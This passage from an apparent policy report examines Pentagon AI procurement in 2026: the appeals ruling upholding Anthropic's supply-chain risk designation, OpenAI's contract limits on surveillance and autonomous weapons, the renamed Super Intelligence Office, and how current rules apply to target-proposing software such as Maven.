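| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why Hegseth acted | Retaliation for Anthropic's public views | Contract talks had failed |
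| Result | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | The designation stands |

The wording of the laws explains much of the split, but the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials pointed out that he announced the decision four days before the formal finding, which they called "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The appeals court acknowledged that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but considered the error harmless.

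On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such petitions are usually long shots, but thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve the odds. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, is more confident, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. Contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

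The ruling could affect other suppliers too. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates. Every AI supplier trains its models, and most can update them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the law against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

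### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI runs them only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and has its own security-cleared staff involved.

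The published clause on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's list. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But current policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may forbid very little. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The clause cites the 2023 weapons directive by date when it requires testing, but the phrase about human control has no date, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether later changes apply.

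The cloud restriction is probably the stronger safeguard, because a drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a data centre. A weapon with a working connection still could, so the restriction makes it harder but not impossible to build a fully autonomous weapon with OpenAI's models.

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers that the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks on 1 May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven that day. In July the Office of Senator Warren, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), pressed the department about misuse of the tools and about telling Congress and the public how it uses them. The other seven suppliers do not appear to have published contract terms as detailed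 as OpenAI's, so a legislator cannot tell whether the same limits apply to all eight.

Neither company's limits prohibit the use of AI in target selection when a person gives the final approval. Anthropic's limits did not prevent the use of Claude in Maven during the Iran campaign.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should set permanent limits, since a company's terms stop applying when the department changes supplier. But where no law sets a limit, "any lawful use" allows everything, and for now a supplier's terms may be the only limit. Congress could settle the matter with a law binding the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

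### Data on Americans and on the department's staff

OpenAI amended its agreement on 2 March to address the purchased records Amodei had written about. The new clause prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons", including with personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

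Because of the word "deliberate," the clause may not cover an analyst who searches purchased phone location data for a foreign suspect and also sees the Americans who were nearby. OpenAI wrote that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, while Amodei wrote that some of it is legal. Both could be right if the department does not count searching purchased records as surveillance. An overseer should therefore ask which commercial datasets the Pentagon buys and which models can search them.

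The department also holds its staff's personnel and medical records. The AI office's power to order the release of data covers these records, subject to security guidelines, and the memorandum granting it does not mention privacy. The Privacy Act of 1974 still applies, but it lets an agency share records with its own officials who need them for their work. The act also requires agencies to publish a notice for each system of records about people. An auditor could compare those notices with the releases the AI office has ordered.

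### The renamed office

President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes continue and the law has not changed. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website names only two leaders, Stanley and Mapes. Earlier versions of the site listed other posts and officials, which outsiders can no longer look up there.

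Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. DefenseScoop reported Colonel Molly Solsbury's appointment in August, but an anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer holds the post and that several other senior posts are empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said reorganising is normal but "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

There may be security reasons for leaving some names off a public website, since foreign spies target the people named. That would not justify withholding the name of Maven's director from Congress, which needs to know whom to question about the programme.

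### Which limits reach decision support

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that proposes a target for someone to approve, and neither do many of the other limits now in force or under discussion.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on software that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver notices under the fiscal 2026 defence act | In force | None, because they cover only the directive on autonomous weapons |
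| OpenAI's contract | In force | The model may propose a target but not take a decision that requires human approval |
| House committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law | Direct, because the Pentagon would have to write rules for such software |
| Senate committee's version | Not yet law | Possibly some, through records of target data, depending on the final definitions |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Governments have agreed to start work | Probably none |
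| American and Chinese statements on human control | No joint text | Broad enough in wording, but impossible to enforce |

The defence bill is the most promising way to get a rule for systems like Maven, and the outcome depends on whether negotiators keep the House wording.

The UN decision on autonomous weapons rules came on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). A clause requiring people to verify AI-selected targets had already been removed from the draft. Restoring it would be the clearest sign that the rules will cover decision support.

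Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and China's account also called for human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement included the agreement Bessent described. Even a written agreement would need to define "involved", since the word covers a commander who approves a list of 50 targets after a glance. In 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge is clearer, but it would still allow software to recommend a launch to the person who decides.
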